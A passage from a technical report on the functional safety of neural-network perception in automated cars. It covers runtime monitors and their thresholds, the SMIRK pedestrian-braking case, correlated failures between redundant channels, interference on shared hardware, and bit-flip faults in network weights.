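| 1,000 original | 937 | 63 | Accepts all |
| 1,000 brightened | 804 | 196 | Rejects all |

This monitor distinguishes familiar from unfamiliar images without error, but it accepts 63 of the network's 259 errors and rejects 804 correct answers. It catches a smaller share of errors when unfamiliar images are rare. If one image in 100 is brightened, 10,000 images contain about 624 errors on original images, which the monitor accepts, and 20 on brightened ones, which it rejects, so it catches about 3 per cent of all errors.

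It is also unclear where unfamiliarity begins. The network still classifies four out of five images correctly at a factor of two, so an engineer could reasonably set the limit above or below two. An object from a class the network does not have is a clearer case, because no answer can be right. In experiments with 27 sets of unfamiliar images and two types of network, Guérin and colleagues found that very good results at spotting unfamiliar images can give a false impression of safety. Those results also did not show which monitor was best at catching errors.

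### Tuning a threshold for an unknown shift

The threshold matters as much as the score, and developers have to set it before they know what inputs the car will encounter. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (Dang, Delmas and colleagues, 2024) tests how much this worsens monitor performance. It evaluates 24 monitors on image classifiers, each with nine kinds of difficult input, including unknown classes, blur, brightness changes and images deliberately altered to mislead the network. Each threshold is set in four ways: with ordinary images only, with examples of the difficulty being tested, with examples of the other eight difficulties, and with examples of all nine.

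Thresholds performed best when tuned on ordinary images plus the difficulty used in the test. Adding the eight other difficulties instead gave no overall benefit over ordinary images alone. Thresholds tuned on data containing all nine difficulties did no better than those tuned with the eight others, because the relevant examples made up too small a share of the data.

The measure that developers optimise also affects the result. Dang and colleagues first used the F1 score, which combines the share of errors that a monitor rejects with the share of its rejections that are justified. In 116 of 864 experiments this led to a monitor that rejected every image. They had more success with the geometric mean,

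g = √(share of errors rejected × share of correct outputs accepted)

which is zero for a monitor that rejects everything. For unknown difficulties, they recommend tuning on ordinary images with this measure.

The study gives statistical rankings rather than detection rates, and its small photographs are very different from motorway scenes. Its finding is still a problem for the usual way of testing monitors, which is to tune and test them on the same kind of difficulty. A team that already has images of a difficulty will normally train the network on them. The monitor is mainly needed for difficulties the team did not anticipate, and its measured performance is least reliable for those.

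### SMIRK, a pedestrian-braking system with a published safety case

In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), Borg, Henriksson and colleagues built an autoencoder into a complete braking function to check its inputs, and published the code, data and safety case. This is earlier work with a small detector, but it shows in unusual detail how such a check affects a safety requirement.

SMIRK brakes for pedestrians on simulated country roads. A radar first finds an object that the car would hit in less than four seconds. A YOLOv5 network then searches the camera image for a pedestrian. If it finds one, the autoencoder examines the part of the image around the detection, and a few rules check that the result is plausible, for example that the pedestrian is not in midair. SMIRK brakes only if the detection passes these checks.

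A rejection by the autoencoder therefore prevents braking. This is meant to stop the car from braking for something that is not a pedestrian, which Borg and colleagues call ghost braking. The autoencoder runs only after a detection, so it cannot help when the detector misses a pedestrian.

The developers first gave the autoencoder the whole image. This looked promising for nightfall and heavy fog, but the error barely changed when a simple shape stood on the road, so they switched to the area around the detection. They set the threshold at a mean squared error of 0.004, at which the autoencoder rejected about as many validation images as there were outliers, all of which were cylinders. Within ten metres the autoencoder could not reliably tell cylinders from pedestrians, so the developers turned it off at that range. They also adopted the policy "once an anomaly, always an anomaly", under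 which an object stays rejected after the autoencoder rejects it once.

Engineers who had not developed the network then tested it on figures and shapes that were not in the training data. These are the results for pedestrians and objects within 80 metres, except where the table gives another distance:

| Measure | Limit | Detector alone | With autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| False detections | – | 330 | 23 |
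| False detections per 100 images | 0.1 | 0.21 | 0.015 |
| Missed pedestrians | – | 210 | 2,972 |
| Miss rate within 50 m | 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| Five-image sequences with two or more misses | 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The autoencoder removed 93 per cent of the false detections and rejected every simple shape, but it also increased the number of missed pedestrians fourteenfold. Borg and colleagues conclude that the system meets all its requirements, but the limit in the last row is doubtful. The written requirement allows two or more misses in only 1 per cent of sequences, and the system with the autoencoder does not meet it.

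The autoencoder caused 2,762 additional misses, all within 50 metres, and 2,546 of them involved one test figure, a male construction worker. The detector had found this figure in 99.9 per cent of the images. The worker was new to the autoencoder, which may have rejected him because of his work clothes. But the other two test figures, a child and a woman in business dress, were also new, and it seldom rejected them. The rejected detections of the worker were correct, and construction workers are especially likely to be standing on a road.

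In tests of the complete system, SMIRK began braking at the first opportunity in all 25 pedestrian scenarios and avoided a collision in 23. In the other two, the pedestrian started only 15 or 20 metres from the car. SMIRK never braked for a simple shape.

Accepting more missed pedestrians to reduce ghost braking makes some sense in SMIRK, because a driver is watching the road. Borg and colleagues judged that the driver can easily brake for a missed pedestrian but has no chance to counteract ghost braking. The same choice would be dangerous in the Level 3 motorway system, where nobody is watching the road.

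Borg and colleagues report that SMIRK operates only in clear daylight, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. The simulated surroundings hardly vary, and the only objects besides pedestrians are five basic shapes. All pedestrians have the same radar signature. The researchers did not systematically study how the safety case would transfer to a real car, and they warn against ever using SMIRK in one.

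### Three monitors on a runway detector

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) compared three monitors on a small YOLOv5 network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. The test set had 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways that were not in the training data. The network was wrong on 20.2 per cent of the images, by a strict standard for how closely it must outline the runway.

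The first monitor checks whether the aircraft's position and attitude lie within the permitted approach. The second computes the image's brightness, colour saturation, entropy (roughly, how varied its pixel values are) and amount of edges, and rejects the image if any of these is extreme compared with the training images. The third uses activation boxes, drawn only around correct detections.

Dario and colleagues give their results as shares of all images. Recalculated as shares of the wrong and the correct outputs, they look like this:

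| Monitor | Wrong outputs rejected | Correct outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Position and attitude | 23% | 20% |
| Image properties | 20% | 19% |
| Activation boxes | 20% | 8% |
| All three | 48% | 39% |

The monitors of image properties and position did little better than rejecting images at random, although the position monitor's main purpose is to enforce the operating conditions, not to find errors. Only the activation boxes clearly separated wrong outputs from correct ones. With all three monitors in use, the system rejected 41 per cent of the images, yet the share of errors among the remaining images fell only from 20.2 to 17.7 per cent.

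The researchers then altered the test images in ways that they had not used to fit the monitors. In each pair of figures below, the first is the share of wrong outputs rejected and the second the share of correct outputs rejected:

| Change to the images | Detector wrong | Image properties | Activation boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 20% / 19% | 20% / 8% |
| Severe fog | 29% | 96% / 94% | 27% / 13% |
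| Medium frosted-glass blur | 39% | 16% / 22% | 16% / 18% |
| Severe noise | 82% | 100% / 100% | 6% / 46% |

The image-property monitor recognised fog and noise very well, but it rejected nearly every image, including those that the detector got right. It largely missed frosted-glass blur, apparently because this blur does not change any of the four properties enough.

Under severe noise, the activation boxes rejected 46 per cent of the correct outputs and only 6 per cent of the wrong ones. A likely reason is that this monitor examines the activations behind each detection. If noise prevents the detector from finding the runway, there are no activations to examine, and the monitor accepts the image. The motorway system would have the same problem if its detector missed an obstacle and the lane appeared empty.

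Dario and colleagues recommend checking the image first and then the activations. They also conclude that these monitors reject too many correct outputs to be used in safety-critical systems.

Ferreira and colleagues describe a better result from Cofer and colleagues, who combined four monitors on an aircraft that steers itself on the ground. In their tests, the monitors kept the aircraft on the runway every time the network would have steered it off. But a car on a motorway, unlike a taxiing aircraft, often cannot stop safely when a monitor raises an alarm. Ferreira and colleagues also cite a benchmark in which several methods performed poorly despite good results in the papers that introduced them.

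### What the standard can credit

Hardware faults are the easiest case. If a camera defect makes images noisy and the monitor detects it in time, a team could count the defect towards diagnostic coverage, as with a frozen output. The monitor of image properties rejected almost every noisy image, even at the lowest noise level, but tests with realistic faults would have to confirm this result.

ISO 21448 covers misses by a network that has no fault, and the monitor's measured performance can support the argument under that standard that the remaining risk is acceptable. The monitor would have to be very good to make much difference. In their example of the partly blocked lane, Werling and colleagues allowed at most five failures in ten million encounters. A network that misses one vehicle in 1,000 would miss 10,000 in that many encounters, so the monitor would have to catch 99.95 per cent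 of the misses to meet that limit. The three monitors on the runway detector together caught 48 per cent of its errors.

These monitors do not qualify for ASIL decomposition, which would give the largest benefit, because they cannot meet the braking requirement without the network. An autoencoder that checks whether an image looks normal, for example, cannot detect a lorry in it.

A learned monitor also has the same assurance problem as the model it checks. Nobody can fully specify what counts as an unfamiliar input, and there is no agreed way to develop an autoencoder to ASIL D. If the monitor was trained on the same images as the detector, both may fail on the same inputs.

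In SMIRK, meeting a safety requirement depends on such a monitor. The detector alone exceeded the limit for false detections by a factor of two, and only the autoencoder brought the system below it, so it would be misleading to call the autoencoder an additional safeguard. Borg and colleagues sensibly treat the detector and the autoencoder as parts of one learned component, with one safety case and joint tests. This does not lower any ASIL, but it does reveal the additional missed pedestrians.

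Some of these monitors are conventional programs. Comparing four image properties with fixed limits takes very little code, and a team could develop that code to ASIL D with the methods in Part 6. But the limits come from data, so even a flawless program would reject the same 20 per cent of wrong outputs and 19 per cent of correct ones.

Such a monitor seems better suited to recognising lasting conditions, such as fog, than to catching individual errors. A stopped lorry leaves the motorway system 2.4 seconds to begin braking. Fog often builds up over minutes, so the monitor can average its score over many images and still give the driver the 10 to 15 seconds needed to take over. Engineers can also write a testable requirement for fog, such as that the system must request a takeover when visibility falls below 200 metres, whereas they cannot write one for "images that the network will get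 wrong".

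## Whether the model and its monitor fail independently

A monitor that misses one hazard in 100 reduces accidents a hundredfold only if its misses are independent of the network's failures. If the monitor tends to fail in the same scenes as the network, the reduction is much smaller. ASIL decomposition also requires independence, so a team that pairs a learned component with a second element has to look for anything that could make both fail at once.

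### Looking for shared causes

Part 9 of the standard (ISO, 2018) calls this search dependent-failure analysis. Clause 7 covers it, and an informative annex gives a framework for identifying dependent failures. *ISO 26262 Independence and Related Terms*, an explanatory article by the functional-safety company exida, describes the analysis as a way to determine whether a single event or cause could violate a safety goal through elements that should be independent.

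Engineers often do dependent failure analysis in a spreadsheet. *How Important is Dependent Failure Analysis in ISO 26262*, from the engineering company Embitel, shows a layout with one sheet for cascading failures and another for common-cause failures. Engineers choose which elements to compare, with redundant elements an obvious choice, and record their reasons. They then look for causes that the elements share and for ways to prevent or control each one. The standard offers categories of causes but no simple way to measure how much dependence is acceptable, so engineers rely heavily on judgement.

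Suppose the motorway system has a camera network and a second network that detects obstacles with lidar. A conventional analysis would ask about their power supply, clock and computer. Learning adds causes of its own:

| Shared cause | How it could make both networks miss an obstacle |
|---|---|
| Training data | The same test cars recorded both data sets and never met an overturned lorry |
| Labels | Annotators marked obstacles in the camera images and copied the marks to the lidar data, so both sets lack any object they overlooked |
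| Pretrained layers | Both networks contain layers that a supplier had already trained on one collection of data |
| Sensors | Both sensors rely on the same calibration data or sit behind the same dirty panel |
| Hard scenes | Heavy spray hides a dark lorry from the camera and scatters the laser pulses |

Using different sensors helps with some causes. Direct sunlight can blind a camera while a radar keeps measuring distances correctly. But *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) identifies faults that defeat this redundancy. A software fault can freeze or delay the sensor data before the system combines them. A calibration fault shifts the positions the system calculates, even though each sensor appears healthy. If a lidar's assumed direction is wrong by one degree, an object 100 metres away appears about 1.7 metres to one side, which could place a stopped lorry partly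 outside the lane.

Two networks trained from scratch on separately recorded data, with separate annotators, can still fail together because they drive on the same roads and some scenes are hard for both. Engineers cannot find and remove a hard scene as they would a fault, so two channels can pass a careful dependent-failure analysis and both miss the same lorry.

### Why multiplying failure rates gives the wrong answer

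Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, worked out the effect of hard inputs for NASA. They imagined all the versions of a program that separate teams might write for one task. For each input x, θ(x) is the proportion of those versions that fail on it. If two teams work separately, the chance that both of their versions fail on x is θ(x)². Averaging over all inputs gives

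P(both fail) = E[θ²] = p² + Var(θ)

where p is the average failure probability of one version. The first term is what an engineer gets by multiplying the two failure rates. The second is the variance of θ, which measures how much difficulty differs between inputs. It is zero only if every input is equally hard.

Suppose 1 per cent of road scenes are hard, each channel fails in 1 in 100 of them, and neither ever fails elsewhere. Each channel then fails once in 10,000 scenes. Multiplication predicts a joint failure once in 100 million scenes. But joint failures happen only in hard scenes, where their probability is 1 in 10,000, so the true rate is one in a million, 100 times higher. The table compares this with two other cases in which each channel fails equally often:

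| Share of scenes that are hard | Chance that a channel fails in a hard scene | Each channel fails | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 million |
| 1% | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a million |
| 0.01% | Certain | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

In the last row the second channel is useless, and tests of each channel by itself could not reveal this.

Adding channels also helps less than it would if they failed independently. Eckhardt and Lee calculated how many versions a majority vote would need to fail less than once in a billion inputs, if each version failed twice in 10,000. Five would be enough if failures were independent, but 17 were needed under a pattern of difficulty across inputs that they considered reasonable, and had to assume because hardly any data existed. Voting makes failure more likely on any input where more than half of all possible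 versions fail. For example, when each of three channels has a 60 per cent chance of missing an obstacle, a two-out-of-three vote misses it 65 per cent of the time.

A camera network and a rule-based monitor are not two versions of the same thing, so they need a more general formula. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), on AI models that write and check software, treats such unlike pairs by giving each member its own difficulty function. For a network with failure probability n(x) and a monitor that misses the resulting error with probability m(x),

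P(both fail) = E[n] · E[m] + Cov(n, m)

The covariance is positive if the same scenes tend to be hard for both channels. It can also be negative, which is the mathematical argument for using different sensors. In the example, suppose low sun makes 1 per cent of scenes hard for a camera, and metal plates on the road make a different 1 per cent hard for a radar. If the two sets never overlap, the channels never fail together, which is better than if they failed independently. If a tenth of the camera's hard scenes are also hard for the radar, they fail together once in ten million scenes.

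Whether a model and its monitor fail independently therefore depends on the specific pair and the operating conditions. A radar monitor that works well with one camera network may work badly with another, and a change in the weather or the route can affect how independently the same pair fails.

### Twenty-seven programs for the same task

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested the assumption on ordinary software. They asked 27 students at two American universities to each write a program from the same specification, which was to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. They told the students not to discuss the work with each other, and each program had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment.

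In a million further tests, six of the programs never failed and 23 succeeded more than 99.9 per cent of the time. But two or more programs failed on the same test 1,255 times, compared with about 126 expected if their failures had been independent. On two of the tests, eight programs failed.

Four students made the same mistake of comparing the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers store numbers with limited precision. Others forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. About half of the faults appeared in two or more programs, and the shared faults that Knight and Leveson first examined all occurred at both universities. They did not blame the specification, which they had refined after an earlier experiment.

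Supporters of multi-version programming attacked the study, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. They had originally concluded that redundant software may be less reliable than the assumption of independent failures predicts, but not that it is useless, and had cautioned that the result might not extend to other programs.

A repeat with AI programmers found the same problem. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the old specification to 69 combinations of coding tool, language model and programming language. They kept the 48 programs that passed 200 tests. In a million tests, two or more programs failed on the same test 429 times, against a prediction of about 115. Many had calculated the circle through three points when the task called for the smallest circle containing them.

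Changing the programming language did not prevent this. Of the 146 pairs of programs in different languages where both programs had some failures, 81 failed on exactly the same tests. Carmakers' conventional monitors may have the same problem, because two teams working from the same requirement, or two coding tools trained on similar material, may misunderstand the requirement in the same way.

### Shared errors in neural networks

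Networks trained for the same task also make many of the same errors. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic, 2021) measured this with the correlation between two networks' errors. The correlation is 1 if both networks are wrong on exactly the same images and 0 if their errors are independent.

When the networks were trained on the same images, the correlation was 0.71 for handwritten letters and about 0.74 for small colour photographs. Giving them different architectures or different starting parameters hardly changed it. Training them on separate images reduced it to about 0.58 for the letters and 0.66 for the photographs. In a third experiment, five networks were given views of three-dimensional digits from different angles, as a crude substitute for different sensors, and the average correlation fell to about 0.25.

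If each of two networks has a failure probability p and their errors have a correlation ρ, both fail with probability

p² + ρp(1 − p)

For two networks that each miss one obstacle in 1,000, the measured correlations would give these results:

| Pair of networks | Correlation | Joint misses per million obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Same training images (letters) | 0.71 | 710 |
| Separate training images (letters) | 0.58 | 580 |
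| Different views of digits | 0.25 | 251 |
| Hypothetical near-independent pair | 0.01 | 11 |
| Independent pair | 0 | 1 |

A single network would miss 1,000. Even a correlation of 0.01, far below anything in these experiments, limits the reduction in misses from adding a second network to about a hundredfold. In the BMW example of three sensors that vote on pedestrians, the same correlation would raise the estimated failure rate from 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ to as much as 6.7 × 10⁻⁵.

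These figures are only a guide, because the networks in the experiments were wrong on between 9 and 34 per cent of images. Errors that happen once in 1,000 images may overlap more or less than these did. Gottschalk and colleagues also caution that their results do not directly apply to sensors as different as cameras, lidar and radar.

The researchers sorted the letters into eight groups by how uncertain the two networks were. The correlation was 1.0 in the most confident group, even with separate training data, and lowest in the least certain group. This is a problem for monitors that rely on uncertainty, because they cannot detect confident errors, and those were the errors a second network was most likely to repeat. Wrong labels might explain part of the high correlation, since two networks that correctly recognise a mislabelled letter will both count as wrong.

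The researchers also tried to train networks to make different errors, by penalising one for repeating the other's mistakes. A moderate penalty lowered the correlation to about 0.5 and made the pair's combined answer about one percentage point more accurate. A severe penalty lowered the correlation to below 0.3, but mainly because the networks made more errors, with average accuracy falling from over 91 per cent to about 72.

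The inputs that cause shared errors can be hard to guess. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (2023) compares the rate at which deployed models fail together to the rate expected if they failed independently. The images that every model got wrong did not seem inherently harder for people. A safety engineer who lists scenes that look difficult, such as fog or glare, may therefore miss some on which both the model and its monitor fail.

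Showing that a correlation is low enough takes a great deal of data. For the two networks in the table to approach the independent figure of one joint miss in a million, their correlation would need to be about 0.001. By the method of Gottschalk and colleagues, confirming this takes at least three million obstacles, about as many as testing the pair directly. Butler and Finelli argue similarly about conventional software in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, saying that at extremely low failure rates, no experiment can justify the assumption that separately written programs fail independently, and that the other arguments for it are too weak to take it for granted.

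### A better controller beside the same monitor

In *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022) showed in simulation how a safety case can go wrong if it relies on separate tests of a learned controller and its monitor. Separate testing would make the safety case much simpler. Engineers would multiply the rate at which the controller creates hazards by the share of hazards the monitor fails to handle, and after each retraining they would only need to measure the controller again.

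The controller was a single neural network that learned by trial and error to drive a car in the CARLA simulator. The monitor was a conventional program with its own lidar. It compared two successive measurements to estimate how fast the car was approaching an object, calculated the braking distance and applied the emergency brakes if the gap was too small. The design closely follows the usual advice, since the monitor used a different sensor and involved no learning.

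The researchers saved the controller at five stages of its training and tested each version in 2,400 scenarios. They made the scenarios by combining 150 routes through a town, four levels of traffic and different random settings. The easiest level had 30 pedestrians and 15 other vehicles, and the harder ones doubled the pedestrians, the vehicles or both.

Each trip ran first without the monitor, until the car crashed or arrived. The researchers then repeated the recorded trip with the monitor but let it brake only in the last two seconds before the crash. Otherwise, an early false alarm could have slowed the car and kept it from meeting the same hazard. The monitor's *coverage* is the share of crashes that it prevented. The following results are for the level with twice as many vehicles:

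| Training stage | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes per km without the monitor | 0.96 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.51 |
| Coverage | 71% | 75% | 71% | 73% | 60% |
| Crashes per km with the monitor | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.20 |

From stage 2 to stage 5, the controller's crash rate fell by 26 per cent without the monitor but rose by 18 per cent with it. Further training reduced the crashes that the monitor would have prevented anyway from 0.52 to 0.31 per kilometre, but the crashes that the monitor could not prevent rose from 0.17 to 0.20.

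The same reversal occurred at all four traffic levels, although the increase was only 4 per cent at the easiest level. Averaged over the levels, the car with the monitor crashed 0.154 times per kilometre at stage 2 and 0.174 times at stage 5. An engineer who assumed that the coverage measured at stage 2 still held at stage 5 would have predicted 0.107 crashes per kilometre, which is 39 per cent too low.

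The monitor was still worth having, because it prevented more than half of the crashes at every stage. However, the experiment could not measure how many crashes the monitor might cause. By stage 5, the monitor raised a false alarm in about 0.8 per cent of simulation steps in the two levels with more vehicles, which is nearly five a minute at ten steps a second.

Terrosi and colleagues present the result as proof that the effect can occur, not as an estimate of how common it is. They studied one immature controller that still crashed every few kilometres, and a mature product might behave differently. But because the effect can occur, a safety argument cannot take the monitor's coverage for granted.

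### Testing the pair after every update

Carmakers retrain networks with data from their vehicles and release the new versions as software updates. If the network is rated QM(D) under an ASIL D monitor, engineers have to measure again after an update how well the monitor protects the new version, though they do not have to review the monitor's code again.

An update that reduces a network's misses can still let more obstacles past the network and its monitor combined. Suppose the network misses one obstacle in 1,000 and the monitor catches 90 per cent of those misses, so one obstacle in 10,000 gets past both. An update then halves the network's misses. If the monitor catches only 75 per cent of the remaining misses, one obstacle in 8,000 gets past both. The update makes the system safer overall only if the monitor catches more than 80 per cent of them.

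The choice of training data could make this more likely. Recordings of the monitor's interventions are an obvious source of difficult examples, but they show failures the monitor already handles. Terrosi and colleagues leave open whether training on the monitor's alerts would worsen the loss of coverage. They also point out that a controller might learn bold manoeuvres that it could complete safely but that make the monitor brake hard.

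They conclude that engineers must assess the whole architecture whenever the learned component changes, which takes much more work than testing the parts separately. For a perception network, a team could run the old and new versions on the same recorded sensor data and count, for each version, the obstacles that both the network and the monitor miss. A network that steers the car needs a simulation, because a new version may take the car somewhere that the recording does not show. The team also needs to review the dependent-failure analysis again, for example to check whether the new version uses pretrained layers that the monitor already contains.

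### Separate encoders and one shared transformer

Some designers want to put the redundancy inside a single model. *Towards Safety-Compliant Transformer Architectures for Automotive Systems* proposes this for transformers, networks that divide their input into small pieces and learn how strongly each piece should influence the others. Each sensor has its own encoder, which turns its raw measurements into a list of numbers. The transformer combines the encoders' outputs into a shared internal description of the scene, which other parts of the network turn into detected objects or driving commands.

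If a camera fails, the lidar encoder can still supply information, and the car might continue with reduced performance. The paper compares this with redundant subsystems under ASIL decomposition. It says separating the encoders "structurally parallels" the standard's requirement for freedom from common-cause failures, and compares the learned combination to hardware that votes between channels.

The comparison does not hold for the shared transformer. Both sensors may detect a stopped lorry correctly, but if the transformer has learned to give little weight to echoes from stationary objects, the output can still show an empty lane. A bug or corrupted parameter in the transformer also affects all the encoders' output. Because both paths depend on the transformer, it would keep ASIL D, and it is the largest part of the system and the hardest to understand. A conventional voter instead receives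 two complete answers and compares them with a rule that engineers can check.

Training also links the encoders. Developers who train them together with the transformer optimize the combined result, so neither encoder has to be sufficient alone. The network might rely almost entirely on the camera in daylight and learn little about driving with lidar.

The implementation in the paper joins the sensors even earlier. It projects the lidar points onto the camera image, fills in the gaps to make a depth map, and aligns this map with the camera image before one standard vision transformer processes the result. The two sensors therefore share a calibration, an image format and an encoder. The calibration fault described earlier would put the depth values on the wrong parts of the image, and *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* warns that reweighting each sensor's features cannot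 correct such an offset unless the system actively monitors the calibration.

This concept paper reports no experiments and leaves verifying independence to future work. The design could still make a car more robust to a broken sensor, which a team can test by switching sensors off, but it does not provide two elements for decomposition. Gottschalk and colleagues likewise think that a single network that fuses all the sensors is suitable only for testing as a whole.

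*Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* makes the same objection to any design that combines camera, radar and lidar into one channel, because their fields of view overlap but the sensing is not independent. It proposes instead a second channel that can operate the car with radar and lidar alone. Such channels can still share training data or face the same hard scenes, but detections don't all have to pass through one learned component, and engineers can count how often each channel fails and how often both fail together.

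### What imperfect diversity is worth

These results do not justify abandoning a second channel. Bloomfield and colleagues call diversity a sound principle for improving safety, but they advise engineers not to assume independence, and to use experimental data on correlated failures where possible.

In the coding experiment, majority voting among imperfectly diverse programs protected well against one bad program but poorly against a shared misunderstanding. Ron and colleagues formed every possible group of three from their 48 programs and let each group decide by majority vote. The average number of failures in a million tests fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. More than half of the single programs' failures came from one very poor program, which the other two members of a group could usually outvote. But nearly a third of the groups still failed, about 416 times each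 on average, mostly because two members shared a mistake.

A team can measure how much a second channel helps by recording each channel's result for every obstacle. Suppose each of two channels misses one obstacle in 1,000. If the pair then meets 30,000 representative obstacles and at least one channel detects each of them, the team can say with 95 per cent confidence that both channels miss the same obstacle less than once in 10,000. That bound is a tenfold improvement over one channel, and it does not assume that the channels fail independently.

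Joint misses are the most useful cases to study. If both channels keep missing dark lorries in spray, engineers can add a sensor that works better in spray or stop offering the function in heavy rain. They then need fresh test data, because the pair will do better on the cases used to improve it.

The team can use the measured rate in its ISO 21448 argument about the remaining risk. The rate would not show whether each channel meets the requirement alone, as it must under decomposition. One miss in 10,000 is still 200 times the limit that Werling and colleagues calculated for the partly blocked lane.

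## Freedom from interference in shared hardware and shared networks

A dependent-failure analysis also has to cover cascading failures, which are most likely when a neural network and its monitor run on the same computer. In *RISC-V Functional Safety for Autonomous Automotive Systems*, Andreasyan, Struve and colleagues (2026) describe a typical mix of ASIL D braking and steering, ASIL B perception and QM infotainment on shared hardware. Schildbach lists this centralised design as one of the difficulties of applying ISO 26262 to automated vehicles.

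When software components on one computer have different ASILs, clause 7.4.8 of Part 6 requires engineers either to develop all of the software to the highest of those ASILs or to ensure that lower-ASIL components do not interfere with higher-ASIL ones, according to an overview by AUTOSAR (2024), an industry partnership that standardises vehicle software. This coexistence rule also covers QM components. If a QM(D) obstacle network can disturb its D(D) monitor, the network must itself meet ASIL D, which removes the benefit of decomposition.

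The rule protects only the component with the higher ASIL. It also requires less than decomposition does, because freedom from interference rules out cascading failures but not common-cause failures.

ZVEI's *Software for Safety-Related Automotive Systems* (2020), a guideline from the German electrical industry association, calls the two choices "maximum ASIL" and "mixed ASIL" design. A maximum ASIL design needs no separation between components, so it avoids the performance loss separation causes, but the team must develop everything to the highest ASIL. Because there is no agreed way to do that for a trained model, a computer that runs one alongside ASIL D software will usually need a mixed design. The mechanisms that separate the components must then meet the highest ASIL.

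Annex D of Part 6 groups the ways in which software can interfere:

| Route | Example | Usual defence |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | A program overwrites another program's data | Memory protection unit |
| Timing and execution | A program blocks another or takes its processor time | Watchdog and time budgets |
| Exchange of information | A message arrives late, twice, altered or from the wrong sender | End-to-end protection |

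### Memory protection and the accelerator

A memory protection unit is a circuit that checks every memory access by a processor core. The operating system assigns each program its own region, and if a program tries to write elsewhere, the circuit blocks the access and raises an alarm. ZVEI considers such a unit typically necessary at ASIL C and D.

A neural network needs far more memory than ordinary control software. *Shedding Light onto Safety Integrity Level and Basic Software Constraints* (Denzinger, Becker and Ulbrich, 2026) describes a real drive controller in which no component has more than 255 kB of program memory. A network with ten million 32-bit weights takes up 40 MB, over 150 times as much. The size alone is not a serious obstacle, because the weights do not change while the car is driving. Engineers can make the memory that holds them read-only and regularly check it against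 a stored checksum. A check every second requires reading 40 MB a second, which is little for a computer that can run such a network.

Neural networks usually run on an accelerator, such as a graphics processor (GPU) or another specialised chip, which is harder to control because it reads and writes memory directly. AUTOSAR warns that a protection unit built into a processor core controls only that core, not other devices with access to memory. If a faulty driver gives the GPU a wrong address for its results, the GPU could overwrite the monitor's data without the core's protection unit detecting it. The accelerator therefore needs its own protection unit, set up by software that meets the monitor's ASIL.

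### Bit flips in weights and activations

Radiation or a low supply voltage can also flip a bit in memory, and the effect of this random hardware fault depends heavily on which bit flips. A 32-bit floating-point number has one sign bit, eight exponent bits, which set the order of magnitude, and 23 bits for its digits. Flipping the highest exponent bit turns 0.5 into about 1.7 × 10³⁸, while flipping the last digit bit changes it by less than a ten-millionth.

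Geissler, Qutub and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Safety Case for Hardware Fault Tolerance in Convolutional Neural Networks*, flipped one random bit per image in three image classifiers. They counted how often this caused an error on an image that the network otherwise classified correctly:

| Network | Flip in a weight | Flip in an activation |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 1.8% | 1.3% |
| VGG-16 | 2.4% | 1.6% |
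| AlexNet | 2.2% | 1.3% |

Over 99 per cent of the errors caused by bit flips in weights came from the highest exponent bit. Only one random flip in 32 hits that bit, so well over half of those flips changed the answer.

Harmful flips produce such enormous values that they are much easier to recognise than unusual scenes, and a simple range check detects them well. Like the activation boxes described earlier, the check compares new activations with the range recorded on training images. In all three networks, it detected about 99 per cent or more of the flips that caused a wrong answer.

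The network can also repair the damage, for example by setting any out-of-range activation to zero. With ten bit flips per image among the sign and exponent bits of the weights, the unprotected networks got at least half of their answers wrong. Setting out-of-range values to zero reduced the share of wrong answers to about 1 per cent or less.

These figures can support a claim of diagnostic coverage, unlike a monitor's detection rate for missed pedestrians, because engineers can estimate how often bits flip. Suppose flips in the weights occur at 1,000 FIT and every flip in the highest exponent bit is dangerous. The dangerous flips then occur at about 31 FIT, three times the whole ASIL D allowance of 10. If a range check detects 99 per cent of them in time, about 0.3 FIT remains.

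Obstacle detectors are also vulnerable. *Hardware faults that matter* (2022) reports a 0.4 to 4.2 per cent chance that a bit flip causes a safety-related error in the detectors it covers. In one detector, a single flip removed over 30 per cent of the correct detections in 0.7 per cent of the images, but the usual accuracy score fell by less than 0.1 per cent. Permanent faults created false objects covering up to about 83 per cent of the image, which in the motorway system could cause the needless braking that Goal 2 forbids.

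Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spatiotemporal-Aware Bit-Flip Injection on DNN-based Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, tested what happens to the car. They flipped two bits in the weights of openpilot, an open-source Level 2 system, as it drove in a simulator. In some runs they picked the bits at random, and in others they searched for the most damaging ones. These are the results when they injected the flips at dangerous moments, such as when the car was close behind another:

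| Bits flipped | Unsafe following distance | Lane departure |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 1% |
| Two random bits | 0.5% | 1% |
| Two chosen bits | 42% | 76% |

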